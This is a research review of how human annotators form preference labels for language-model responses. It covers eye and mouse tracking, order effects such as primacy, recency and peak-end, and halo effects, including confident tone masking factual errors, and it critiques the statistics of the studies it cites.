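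The researchers then tried to predict which response each annotator preferred. Models given only the text were right only about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%, partly because the responses all came from capable models and rarely contained errors that would be obvious to people who didn't know the topic. The researchers then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on features such as reading time, mouse position and how far the annotator got, and it reached 64% accuracy.

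That figure is probably too high. The researchers measured accuracy by splitting the 695 comparisons into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. But they had already used all 695 comparisons to pick the 50 most useful features, so a feature that matched the test labels by luck was more likely to be picked, and would then appear to predict those same labels. Accuracy was 61% when they used all the features.

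Dropping useless features can genuinely improve a model, so the true accuracy could be a little above 61%. Still, the safer estimate of the gain over text alone is about five percentage points rather than nine, or 36 more correct predictions out of 695. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the text-only results come from a different type of model. Adding the 50 selected features to one of the text models raised its accuracy from 55% to 59%, but the selection contributed to this gain too.

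Some of the features cover the whole session, including the time when the annotator was marking a preference or typing the next question. This is a bigger problem for working out what caused the label, because behaviour after the decision can help predict the label but can't have caused it.

The mouse data was more informative than the webcam data. With the selected features, accuracy fell to 61% without the mouse data and to 63% without the gaze data. Annotators have to put the mouse over a long response to scroll through it, so the mouse data is a reasonable guide to how far they read. For short responses, the random forest relied much more on gaze. Annotators who got further through the right-hand response were more likely to prefer it, which fits PreferRead's finding that annotators skipped more of the response they rejected.

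Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a version of DPO, and had another model score the results from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the score by 0.12 points. The version that used the mouse without the webcam raised it by 0.35 points, which is the headline result. The version that used both predicted annotators' choices more accurately, at 64%, but raised the score by only 0.19 points, perhaps because it picked up noise from the webcam.

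### Slower reading of rejected responses

One study, *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict all this because it found that people spent more time per word on rejected responses.

The researchers used a laboratory eye tracker to record 24 people reading pairs of responses from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. For each prompt, they picked the two responses furthest apart in the volunteers' ranking. The readers saw and rated each response separately, then chose between them. The responses were short, averaging 58 words, and the readers' eyes skipped about half the words. Coverage was similar in PreferRead, which is reassuring given PreferRead's unusual blurred screen.

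Readers spent slightly longer on each word of the rejected responses. Cohen's d was about 0.2, meaning the average difference was about a fifth of the typical variation between pairs. Word length doesn't explain this, because longer words take longer to read and the chosen responses had the longer words.

Time per word is very different from total time, which depends on three things:

total time = number of words × coverage × time per word read

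The three text studies are compatible, because people can read rejected text more slowly, skip a larger share of it and still spend less time on it overall. Suppose a chosen response has 100 words and a person reads 60 of them at 0.30 seconds each, for a total of 18 seconds. The rejected response has 70 words, and the same person reads 35 of them at 0.36 seconds each, which is 20% longer per word but a total of only 12.6 seconds. The chosen responses in OASST-ETC did have more words.

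The labels are a more serious problem. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took "chosen" and "rejected" from the original OpenAssistant rankings, but their readers agreed with those labels in only 58% of trials and preferred the "rejected" response in the rest. The study therefore shows mainly how people read responses that earlier volunteers ranked lower, and gives little evidence about how they read responses they reject themselves.

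A rough calculation suggests that the readers' own preferences didn't cause the difference. If they had, the 42% of trials that were mismatched would cancel most of the effect, leaving 16% of its true size (58% minus 42%). The true effect would then have to be about 1.25 to produce the observed 0.2, which is implausibly large for a difference in reading speed.

It seems more likely that the lower-ranked responses were harder to read, or that people read shorter texts more carefully. The researchers also ran a program that predicts reading times from the text alone. It predicted a smaller difference in the same direction, so at least part of the effect probably comes from the words themselves.

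### What gaze can show about causes

Gaze data is most conclusive about text that annotators did not read. If an annotator's eyes never reached the last paragraph, an error there cannot have affected the label. The paragraph's length and layout still could have, because annotators can notice those without reading it.

Text that people did read is much harder to interpret. A snack or a face is visible almost at once, so looking at it for longer reveals little that is new. A response reveals its content as the annotator reads. Someone who continues to the fourth paragraph might find the correct answer there, or a serious mistake, and either could change their choice for a perfectly good reason. A longer dwell time on the chosen response could therefore mean any of the following:

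- the annotator gave it extra weight because they were looking at it, as in the attentional drift-diffusion model
- they read more of it and learned something that counted in its favour
- they had already decided and were just looking at their choice

Timing can help separate these explanations. Researchers could leave out the last second or two before the click and everything after it, then check whether earlier looking still predicts the label. But people might look longer at a response early on because they already like it, so this test would narrow down the explanations without settling which is right.

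Testing whether viewing time affects labels requires controlling what annotators look at, which none of these studies of AI output did. A simple experiment would show the same two responses to different annotators, randomly vary how long each response stays on the screen, and check whether the labels change. If the result resembled that of the face experiment, tripling the viewing time would turn a 50–50 choice into about 59–41. That would matter for close pairs, but it is unlikely to make annotators choose a response that is plainly wrong.

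## How first, last and strongest passages shape an overall judgement

Two annotators can read every word of both responses, agree on which passages are good or bad, and still choose different responses because they give the passages different weights. Eye and mouse tracking can't measure these weights directly. Psychologists have studied them since the 1940s, mostly by giving people a series of words, numbers or events and asking for one overall judgement. Depending on the task, the first items, the last items or the most extreme ones counted for more than the rest.

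### The same traits in a different order

The classic evidence for primacy comes from Asch's *Forming impressions of personality* (1946). Asch read out six traits and asked people to describe the person who had them. One group of 34 heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another group of 24 heard the same words in reverse order.

Most people in the first group described an able person with some faults, while most in the second described a troubled person whose faults got in the way of their abilities. The middle words also seemed to change meaning, as people tended to treat "impulsive" and "critical" as good qualities after "intelligent" and as bad ones after "envious".

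Asch's explanation is that people form an impression from the first words and interpret later words to fit it. Something similar could happen with a model's response. The same caveat might look careful after a clear and correct opening but evasive after a muddled one.

But Asch's results include exceptions. When a new group of 24 people heard both orders one after the other, 10 said their impression had not changed, and some of these said they had waited for the whole list before deciding. In another experiment, a mostly favourable list ended with "evasive". Some people played the word down or ignored it because it didn't fit, while others changed their whole impression because of it. A serious error at the end of a good response might split annotators in the same way, and the average label would not show the split.

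Asch also told 52 people that the first three traits belonged to one person and the last three to another, then revealed that all six described the same person. Thirty-two of them had difficulty forming a single impression, mostly because the two halves seemed to contradict each other. Of the 24 people who heard all six traits as one description, 9 had difficulty, and 2 of those mentioned a contradiction. People seem to reconcile contradictions as they go if they know the parts belong together. Annotators who judge paragraphs separately might therefore notice contradictions they would miss when reading the whole response straight through.

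The effect of order is probably real but modest. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat parts of Asch's work. Sullivan (2018), the only one that tested order, found a small primacy effect.

### Weighted averaging

In the 1960s the psychologist Norman Anderson proposed a simple formula for judgements like these. Each item has a value s and a weight w. People also have an initial impression before they see any items, with its own value s₀ and weight w₀. The overall judgement is the weighted average:

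overall = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Weights that fall from the first item to the last produce primacy, and weights that rise produce recency. Anderson thought primacy occurs because people pay less attention to later items, whereas Asch thought earlier items change the meaning of later ones. Either process can produce the same label, but they suggest different remedies. Getting annotators to read the ending more carefully would help if Anderson is right, but might do little if the opening has already changed how they interpret the ending.

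Because the formula divides by the total weight, adding a decent passage can make a response look worse. Suppose the initial impression is a neutral 5, and it and each passage have a weight of 1. Two passages worth 8 each give an overall judgement of (5 + 8 + 8) / 3 = 7. Adding two more passages worth 6 each lowers it to 6.6, even though they are better than neutral. If the extra passages were also worth 8 each, the judgement would rise to 7.4.

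Under the formula, each passage also matters less as the response gets longer. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) describe three very different kinds of experiment that fit this pattern, including one on the value of used cars. The more sources people had, and the more credible the other sources were, the less any one source affected the judgement. If the initial impression and every passage have equal weight, replacing a passage worth 8 with one worth 2 lowers the overall judgement by 1 point for a five-passage response but by only about 0.55 for a ten-passage response. If annotators average in this way, a factual error lowers their judgement of a long answer less than that of a short one.

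The formula allows either early or late items to weigh more, and experiments have found both. Hendrick and Costantini's *Number averaging behavior* reports two experiments in which people guessed the average of a series of numbers after it ended. The early numbers had more influence in both. This favours Anderson's explanation over Asch's, since a 7 doesn't change its meaning when it follows a 9. But when people lifted six weights in turn and judged their average heaviness, the later ones counted more.

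### When early or late evidence should win

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model to explain why some tasks produce primacy and others recency. In this model, a person starts with a belief and adjusts it as new evidence arrives. Write S for the belief, from 0 to 1, and e for the strength of a piece of evidence, also from 0 to 1. In a simplified version where the person is fully sensitive to new evidence:

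- after favourable evidence, the new belief is S + (1 − S)e
- after unfavourable evidence, the new belief is S − Se

The higher a person's current belief, the more bad evidence lowers it and the less good evidence raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call this a contrast or surprise effect in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*.

Suppose an annotator starts at 0.5 and reads one good passage and one bad one, each with a strength of 0.4. If the good passage comes first, the belief rises to 0.7 and then falls to 0.42. If the bad passage comes first, it falls to 0.3 and then rises to 0.58. In both orders, the later passage determines which side of 0.5 the annotator ends on.

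The gap between the two results is 0.16, the product of the two strengths. Two weaker passages, each of strength 0.2, would produce a gap of only 0.04. The order makes no difference if both passages are good or both are bad. The model therefore predicts a recency effect for mixed evidence, and a larger one when the good and bad parts differ more in quality.

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested these predictions. People showed recency when the evidence was mixed, and the effect was larger when the items were further apart in value. It remained after training designed to help them understand the task. But in a different reasoning task, people showed recency early in practice and lost it with experience, so experienced annotators might be less prone to it.

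All this assumes that people update after each item. Hogarth and Einhorn also considered people who give only one judgement at the end. With a few simple items, these people tend to anchor on the first ones and adjust too little for the rest. With complex items, they can't easily hold everything in mind, so they update as they go, even though nobody has asked them to. In a long series, they become less sensitive to new evidence. The predictions for mixed evidence are roughly these:

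| Evidence | Judgement after every item | One judgement at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| A few complex items | Recency | Recency |
| A long series | A push towards primacy | A push towards primacy |

The model makes no clear prediction for preference labels. An A/B label is a single judgement made at the end, which would point to primacy if the items were simple. A typical response is complex, which points to recency, but it may also be long enough to shift the effect back towards primacy. Under the model, the labelling procedure could also affect which passages count most. For example, later paragraphs might gain weight if annotators had to score each paragraph before choosing.

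### The peak-end rule

The best-known evidence that endings matter comes from studies of pain. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had people hold one hand in painfully cold water. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial added 30 seconds in which the water gradually warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. According to Alfred's online explainer *Peak-end rule*, people preferred to repeat the long trial, even though it involved more total discomfort.

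In a 1996 study, Redelmeier and Kahneman recorded colonoscopy patients' pain throughout the procedure and later asked them how painful it had been overall. The patients' answers depended mainly on their pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. The length of the procedure made little difference, even though it ranged from a few minutes to more than an hour.

A later randomised trial of 682 patients provides better evidence of cause and effect. One of its two groups had a longer procedure with a less painful period added at the end, as Coglode's *Peak-End Rule* describes (though that page seems to credit the trial to the wrong paper). That group remembered the procedure as less unpleasant, but only by about half a point on a ten-point scale.

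According to the peak-end rule, people's overall judgement of an experience is close to the average of its most intense moment and its last one. Duration neglect is the related finding that the length of an experience has little effect on how people judge it afterwards.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from studies of the peak-end rule. The correlation between the peak-end measure and people's overall judgements was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), a large effect that accounts for about a third of the variation in the judgements. The effect of duration was close to zero.

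But the average of all the moments predicted overall judgements about as well as the peak-end measure. The peak and the end are part of that average, so the two measures usually rise and fall together. The meta-analysis shows that the peak and the end are enough to predict judgements well, but not that people ignore the other moments.

Alaybek and colleagues also found that the peak-end measure predicted judgements better than the first moment did. This comparison slightly favours the peak-end measure, because two moments should usually predict better than one, so the result is weaker evidence against Asch than it first appears. Tully and Meyvis disputed the special role of endings in 2016, arguing that people don't inherently give them too much weight. In research on well-being, the peak and end effects also depended on whether people were asked a general or a specific question about the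 past.

### Passages that stand out

Psychologists have known since the 1930s that people remember an item better when it differs from everything around it, such as one red word in a list of black ones. This is called the isolation effect. It also occurs when people form an impression of someone, though the distinctive item has little effect on their recall of the other items.

Remembering an item is different from giving it more weight, especially for annotators, who can look back at the text. In a more relevant experiment, people viewed photographs of someone's behaviour and controlled how long each one stayed on the screen. They looked longer at extreme or negative behaviour and also gave it more weight when judging how likeable the person was.

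Bad items often outweigh good ones. Mellers, Richardson and Birnbaum (1992) discuss the common explanation that people give unfavourable evidence more weight than neutral or favourable evidence, so that one very bad deed can outweigh several very good ones. People might instead weigh everything equally but use the rating scale unevenly, though Mellers and colleagues write that proper tests have contradicted this idea.

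Bad behaviour may carry more weight partly because it is rarer and so more informative. If so, mistakes should gain weight as models improve, because an error stands out more in an otherwise correct answer. But annotators have to recognise the error first, which is difficult on an unfamiliar topic. An obviously clumsy sentence could therefore count against a response more than a false statement that few annotators notice.

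A heavier penalty for bad passages isn't necessarily a bias. The HelpSteer3 guidelines tell annotators to judge errors by their seriousness, so an annotator who rejects a response because of one dangerous sentence may be following instructions.

### Five passages, several verdicts

In this made-up example, two responses each have five passages, scored from 0 to 10. Response A's passages score 8, 5, 5, 2 and 6, in that order. Response B's passages all score 5, so B scores 5 under every rule below, and only A's score changes. For simplicity, the averages leave out the initial impression.

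| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Preferred response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 5.2 | 5 | A |
| Primacy, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5.67 | 5 | A |
| Recency, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.73 | 5 | B |
| Peak-end, with the best passage as the peak | 7 | 5 | A |
| Peak-end, with the worst passage as the peak | 4 | 5 | B |

The primacy score, for example, is (5 × 8 + 4 × 5 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 6) / 15 = 5.67. The peak-end scores average the peak and the last passage, giving (8 + 6) / 2 = 7 and (2 + 6) / 2 = 4.

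Under recency weighting, A loses even though its last passage scores higher than B's, 6 to 5, because its weak fourth passage has four times the weight of its excellent first one. If only the last passage counted, A would win. "Endings matter more" is therefore too vague to predict a label unless we also specify how much of the response counts as the ending.

The peak-end rule has a similar problem. In a painful procedure, the peak is the worst moment, but a response can have both a brilliant passage and a terrible one. Under the rule, Response A has either the highest score in the table or the lowest, depending on which passage counts as the peak.

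The preference given by the plain average is also sensitive to weighting here. If an annotator gives A's weak fourth passage just over a third more weight than each of the others, the preference switches to B. Two annotators who agree on the quality of every passage could easily prefer different responses because they weight the passages differently. Some of the disagreement between annotators may come from these differences in weighting, which more careful reading would not remove.

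### What happens in conversations and searches

Nobody seems to have measured how much the first, last and strongest passages of a single written response each count toward the overall judgement. Several studies have measured this across the turns of a conversation, with conflicting results.

The evidence for early turns comes from *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022), which collected 1,131 conversations in Chinese. In these conversations, 51 users asked questions they genuinely wanted answered, and 25 people with access to search engines played the AI system. After each conversation, the users rated the individual turns and then the whole session. Other people also read and rated the conversations.

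Chu and colleagues then used the ratings of individual turns to predict which of two sessions the same user had rated higher. Giving more weight to early turns improved the predictions, and a turn's position was more useful than its rating or its length.

The improvement was small, though. Accuracy rose from 66.5% with equal weights to 68.0% using averaged ratings from the outside annotators, and from 86.6% to 87.8% using the users' own ratings. The sessions were also short, averaging about three assistant turns, and the first turn probably often dealt with the user's main question. Early turns may therefore have counted more because of what they addressed, and not simply because they came first.

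In the same data, turns with higher ratings also had more weight, which is the opposite of what the research on bad items would suggest. Chu and colleagues think this may be because the outside annotators' low ratings were less reliable. In discussion, however, when two annotators agreed and a third differed by one grade, the group was more likely to move towards the third annotator's view if that annotator was less satisfied. Perhaps the other two had missed a flaw until the third pointed it out.

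Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, found that a successful suggestion in the final turn had more weight in the overall rating than the earlier turns did. Five annotators read each of 40 conversations about film recommendations. They rated three of the recommender's replies in each conversation, then the conversation as a whole. About 11% of the annotators' comments mentioned success at the end.

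The last turn of a conversation with a film recommender often shows whether the user got a film they wanted. If the recommender fails twice and then succeeds, the user still gets a suitable film, so it makes sense to forgive the earlier failures. The closest equivalent in a written response is a solution that reaches the correct answer after some false starts. A friendly closing line gives no similar reason to weigh the ending more heavily.

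Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, also found that later replies counted more. People chatted with one of four chatbots, marked each of its six replies as they went, and scored it from 1 to 5 at the end. Later replies generally had larger coefficients in a regression of the final scores on the marks for each reply. Smith and colleagues call this a possible recency bias.

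The belief-adjustment model predicts a recency effect here, because people gave a judgement after every reply. But a simpler explanation is that the early replies gave people little to judge, since the first lines of these chats were mostly greetings and pleasantries.

Research on web searches suggests a way to reconcile some of these results. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) reports a laboratory study of people doing complex tasks that could take several queries. Within a single query, the relevance of the top results had an important effect on satisfaction, which the paper interprets as primacy. Satisfaction with the session was most closely related to the last query, which the paper interprets as recency. Satisfaction with one query also depended on the other queries in the session.

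A page of search results appears all at once and people usually start at the top, whereas a search session happens over time and its last query may be the one that finds the answer. A written response is more like the page of results, so annotators may be influenced more by its beginning than its end. This is only a weak guess, because even for a single query, the average or maximum usefulness of the documents people clicked on was a much better sign of satisfaction than the relevance of the top results.

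### How well this applies to a written answer

Asch read the traits aloud, so participants couldn't control the order or look back at the list. Annotators can reread any part of a response, and in PreferRead they often returned to a section they had left, so effects that depend on memory should be weaker. In their review of the psychology, Smith and colleagues note that recency is stronger when people judge immediately, while the last items are still fresh. Annotators usually choose soon after reading, but this should matter less when the earlier text is still on the screen.

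Because annotators skip more towards the end of a response, their labels can suggest a primacy effect even if they give equal weight to everything they read. Any test of order effects therefore needs to check whether annotators read the passage in question.

Comparing two responses also makes it unclear which passage comes last. Someone who reads the left response and then the right finishes at the end of the right one, unless they go back. A strong primacy or recency effect across the whole comparison should therefore make one side of the screen win more often. PreferRead found no significant bias towards either side. If most people started on the left, this is decent evidence against a strong order effect between responses, but it doesn't rule out one within each response.

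The pain studies are the hardest to apply to preference labels. Annotators can skim a response, but patients have to undergo the whole colonoscopy. A longer colonoscopy has no benefit for patients as an experience, while an extra paragraph in a response might waste the annotator's time or contain exactly what the user needs. There is therefore little reason to expect annotators to neglect length as patients neglect duration. The milder ending in the trial was also only less of the same pain, whereas the last paragraph of a response can correct, contradict or summarise what came before.

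Of the findings in this section, the extra weight people give to bad items seems most likely to apply to preference labels. It doesn't depend on hearing items one at a time or on forgetting them, and it appeared in the photograph experiment when people controlled their viewing time. Order effects probably matter mainly when two responses are close in quality.

### The experiments that are missing

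The most useful experiment would reorder the passages in a response without changing them. This requires responses whose parts don't depend on each other, such as five separate tips for saving energy at home. Different annotators would each compare one ordering with the same alternative response. Any difference beyond chance in how often they prefer each ordering to the alternative would be an effect of order.

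In the example above, swapping A's first and fourth passages changes its order to 2, 5, 5, 8 and 6. Its plain average and both peak-end scores stay the same, but the primacy score falls from 5.67 to 4.47 and the recency score rises from 4.73 to 5.93, so both of those verdicts reverse. If real labels changed after such a swap, neither equal-weight averaging nor the peak-end rule could explain it. Truncating responses wouldn't test the same thing, because it removes content as well as changing what comes last.

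A second experiment would put the same factual error in the first, middle or last paragraph. Detecting a change in the win rate from 50% to 60% would take roughly 390 independent labels for each version. Even at ten dollars a label, two versions would cost less than $8,000, which is cheap compared with a large preference dataset. Recording how far each annotator read would help separate errors they missed from errors they saw and forgave.

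Researchers could test the peak-end rule by taking a response with a serious flaw in its last paragraph and adding a mediocre but harmless paragraph after it, one that is better than the flawed paragraph but worse than the average of the original response. The peak-end rule predicts that the milder ending would make labelers more likely to prefer the response, just as a milder ending led colonoscopy patients to remember the procedure as less unpleasant. Averaging predicts that it would make them less likely to prefer it. If the new paragraph were better than average, both rules would predict an improvement, and the test couldn't distinguish them.

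One group of annotators could rate each passage separately while another compared the full responses. A regression could then estimate how much the passages in each position contribute to the label, much as Smith and colleagues did for conversation turns. Using separate groups would avoid making people judge step by step, which might itself lead them to give later passages more weight. Researchers would still need to shuffle the passages, because opening paragraphs usually contain the direct answer and may deserve extra weight.

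## How one quality colours the judgement of others

Weighted averaging assumes that annotators judge each part of a response on its own merits and then combine the results. The halo effect, in which a favourable or unfavourable impression of one quality affects judgements of unrelated ones, can break this assumption. For example, an annotator who likes a response's tone might also rate its facts as more accurate. There is good experimental evidence for the effect in judgements of people, and some in judgements of model responses.

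### Ratings that agree too well

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after studying how army officers rated their men. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives some of the results. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.51 with those for physique and 0.64 with those for character (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Across eight judges, ratings for general ability as an officer had an average correlation of 0.67 with ratings for flying ability, a much more specialised skill.

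Thorndike thought correlations like these were "too high and too even". Ratings of intelligence correlated about as strongly with ratings of physique as with ratings of leadership, though you would expect intelligence to have more to do with leadership. He concluded that the judges had a general feeling about each man and let it colour every rating.

Nobody knew the true correlations, which weakens this argument. The fitter cadets may really have been somewhat brighter. Psychologists call a real correlation between qualities "true halo" and any extra correlation the rater adds "illusory halo", although only the second is a halo effect in the usual sense.

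Ratings of AI systems have the same problem. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) analyses ratings of 776 conversations with seven models and finds a correlation of 0.79 between response quality and task completion. The paper's explanation, that models with better responses also complete more tasks, is plausible, but a halo effect could produce the same correlation.

Statistical corrections don't solve this. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, finds correlations of 0.54 to 0.74 between the scores that human raters gave to different traits of an essay. It treats most of this correlation as real overlap between writing skills, and estimates how much remains after allowing for that overlap. Its estimate for the same human raters is 0.00 to 0.26 when the analysis covers only humans, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also includes AI judges.

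Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, suggested that applied researchers stop using measures of halo as outcomes, because these measures mix up true halo (the real correlation between qualities) and illusory halo. In an experiment reported in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the real correlation between qualities varied widely, but this had only a small effect on the correlations in their ratings. Strong correlations between ratings are therefore weak evidence that the qualities themselves are correlated.

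### The warm and cold lecturer

To test whether one quality colours people's judgement of others, researchers can vary that quality, keep the others fixed, and see whether ratings of the fixed ones change. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, did this with two interviews of the same lecturer, a Belgian who spoke English with a noticeable French accent. In one seven-minute video he was warm, enthusiastic and respectful of his students. In the other he was cold and distrustful, and said he gave weekly quizzes because students couldn't be trusted to do the reading.

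Each of 118 Michigan students watched one version. They rated how much they liked the lecturer on an eight-point scale, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating". The average liking score was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and they split about evenly on his accent. Most who saw the cold version found his appearance and mannerisms irritating, and a large majority disliked his accent.

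The lecturer might have smiled more when he was being warm, which would have made him actually better looking. To check this, the researchers showed the videos without sound to another 34 students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between versions. The group was small, but a difference as large as the original one would probably have shown up. The silent videos couldn't test his accent, though, so the result for accent is less secure.

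Nisbett and Wilson also asked the students what had influenced them. Most denied that liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version thought instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. The researchers concede that this could be partly true if those features were unattractive to begin with.

Annotators of preference data often have to explain their choices, as in HelpSteer3 and PreferRead. An annotator who chose a response for its tone could sincerely give accuracy as the reason.

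Halo effects also occur when people judge writing. In a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall, 60 male students graded an essay on a scale from 1 to 9. Some saw a photo of its supposed author, either an attractive or an unattractive woman, and the rest saw no photo. A good essay averaged 6.7 with the attractive photo and 5.9 with the unattractive one. A poor essay averaged 5.2 and 2.7, a gap about three times as large. With no photo the poor essay averaged 4.7, so most of that gap came from lower scores for the unattractive author.

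### Text that is easy to read

Annotators notice how easily a response reads. The ease with which the mind takes in information is called processing fluency. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews psychological research in which people tended to judge information as truer when it was easier to process. Clear presentation, repetition or a familiar accent can have this effect.

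Mistaking fluency for truth has been treated as a halo effect, in which an annotator's good opinion of the whole response raises their rating of its accuracy. But a claim might also feel true because it was easy to read, without the annotator first forming that opinion. A single accuracy rating can't distinguish these two explanations.

Elangovan and colleagues are particularly worried about medical studies. Of 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, 9 measured factual correctness and completeness with scales that record a reader's perception. Such a study could conclude that a model is as accurate as a doctor when the model only writes well.

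People don't always confuse the two. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) describes an analysis of summaries from 2004 that human judges had scored for language quality and for how well they covered the source. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, although summaries needed good language to score highly on coverage. It may help that judges have something definite to check coverage against. A response's accuracy is harder to judge when the facts are not on the screen.

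### Confident tone and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether one quality of a model's response affects how annotators judge another. Their first evidence came from an attention check, in which they showed a response under a different prompt from the one it was written for, next to a normal response from the same model. The misplaced response was obviously irrelevant, but it had no particular reason to contain more false statements, and the instructions told annotators to judge facts regardless of the request.

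Annotators still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced responses, but not more repetition, refusals or formatting errors. Refusals are easy to see, while factual errors take work to check, so an overall impression may have more influence where checking is harder.

The main experiment varied tone. The researchers gave five models hidden instructions to be cautious and uncertain, or to be authoritative and persuasive "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic". Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Separate groups of annotators scored overall quality, looked for errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity, across 1,500 responses in total. Since an instruction might change how many errors a model really makes, the researchers checked about 300 responses themselves. These are the shares of responses with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

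| Tone of response | Annotators' figure | Researchers' figure | Annotators' figure as a share of the researchers' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Annotators marked about a third as many errors in assertive responses as in cautious ones, even though the researchers found about twice as many in the assertive ones. The last column only approximates a detection rate, because annotators and researchers may have marked different responses, and the researchers checked only a sample.

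That sample was small. The researchers' percentages match 6 errors in 48 cautious responses, 12 in 59 normal ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the apparent rise in real errors could easily be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But the main result doesn't depend on that rise. If errors were equally common in every tone, annotators should have marked them about equally often, and they didn't.

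The instructions told annotators to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they may have done little of this. They earned £0.60 per pair and a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error. The effect of tone might be smaller if annotators had more time and better pay.

Annotators could also be treating a confident tone as direct evidence of accuracy, because people who sound sure are sometimes right. That would explain the missed factual errors without any halo effect, but not the results for repetition. Annotators marked repetition in 1.2% of assertive responses and the researchers in 10.5%, compared with 3.2% and 5.1% for the normal tone. A confident tone isn't evidence that a text avoids repetition, so this looks more like a halo effect. The counts are again small, and tone had no significant effect on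 how often annotators marked contradictions, irrelevance or bad formatting.

According to processing fluency theory, simple text should seem truer, but Hosking and colleagues expected complex language to make the writer seem knowledgeable. Annotators marked factual errors in 5.1% of simple responses and 4.4% of complex ones, which is not a significant difference. Either both effects were weak, or they roughly cancelled out.

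Hosking and colleagues also found that error marks predicted overall quality scores better when the same person had given both. They call this priming, meaning that the checklist changed what annotators valued. But one person's ratings would probably agree with each other more than two people's would anyway, and a halo effect would increase that agreement.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in this experiment are very old, and there seems to be no direct replication with stronger ones. Stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, so annotators may rely on tone even more, but this is a guess.

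*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports a related experiment on stated confidence with 1,364 people. Participants answered questions, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. When they saw only the answer, their accuracy rose from 63% to 69% and their average confidence from 67% to 78%. When they also saw how confident the model was, their accuracy rose from 62% to 70% and their confidence from 69% to 85%. Seeing the model's confidence therefore added about 5 points to the gain in confidence but only about 2 points to the gain in accuracy. The experiment measured trust in an answer, not how well people find errors in a long response.

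The closest evidence from recent models is in Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 analysis of 50,769 decisive votes between 51 models. Responses whose confidence better matched the grounds for it were slightly less likely to win. A response better calibrated by one standard deviation would have about a 48% chance of beating an otherwise equal one (odds ratio 0.91). This is weak support for Hosking and colleagues' result, because a language model scored the calibration and nobody varied it experimentally.

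### Five ratings and one overall judgement

HUMAINE also provides the largest set of ratings that might show a halo effect. Each participant talks to two anonymous models about a topic of their choice, then compares them on task performance, communication style, interaction fluidity, and trust and ethics, and picks an overall winner. Prolific ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for many ratings, and found that a single factor explains 65% of the variance across all five ratings. Prolific interprets this as participants mostly recording one overall preference, which the four separate ratings partly repeat.

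The 65% implies a typical correlation between ratings of roughly 0.56 to 0.65, depending on the type of factor analysis and assuming that all pairs correlate equally. This is similar to the 0.51 to 0.64 that Thorndike found for a single judge. In HUMAINE, as in Thorndike's data, the qualities being rated may themselves be related, since a model that understands the question better will probably complete the task better and be easier to talk to. One of the five ratings is also the overall winner, which is supposed to summarise the others, so a large shared factor is partly built in. The 65% is therefore better understood as an upper limit on what a halo effect could contribute to the shared part of these ratings, although Prolific calls the result itself a halo effect.

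Prolific's best programs predict the winner about 66% of the time, which is close to the common factor's 65% share of the variance. The match is probably a coincidence, because a share of variance and a rate of correct guesses are different quantities, and random guessing already gets 50%. Prolific thinks it probably isn't a coincidence, but under standard assumptions, someone who knew the common factor exactly would pick the winner about 80% of the time.

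Participants did sometimes separate the qualities. In about 42% of votes, the ratings all favoured the winner, except for at most one tie. In another 41%, some favoured the winner and the rest were ties. In the remaining 17%, at least one rating favoured the losing model. The underlying paper, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow's *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), covers an earlier set of 28 models and 23,404 participants. It found that 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties, against 10% for the overall winner. In most comparisons with an overall winner, then, that model did not also win on trust, so a favourable impression does not always spread to other qualities.

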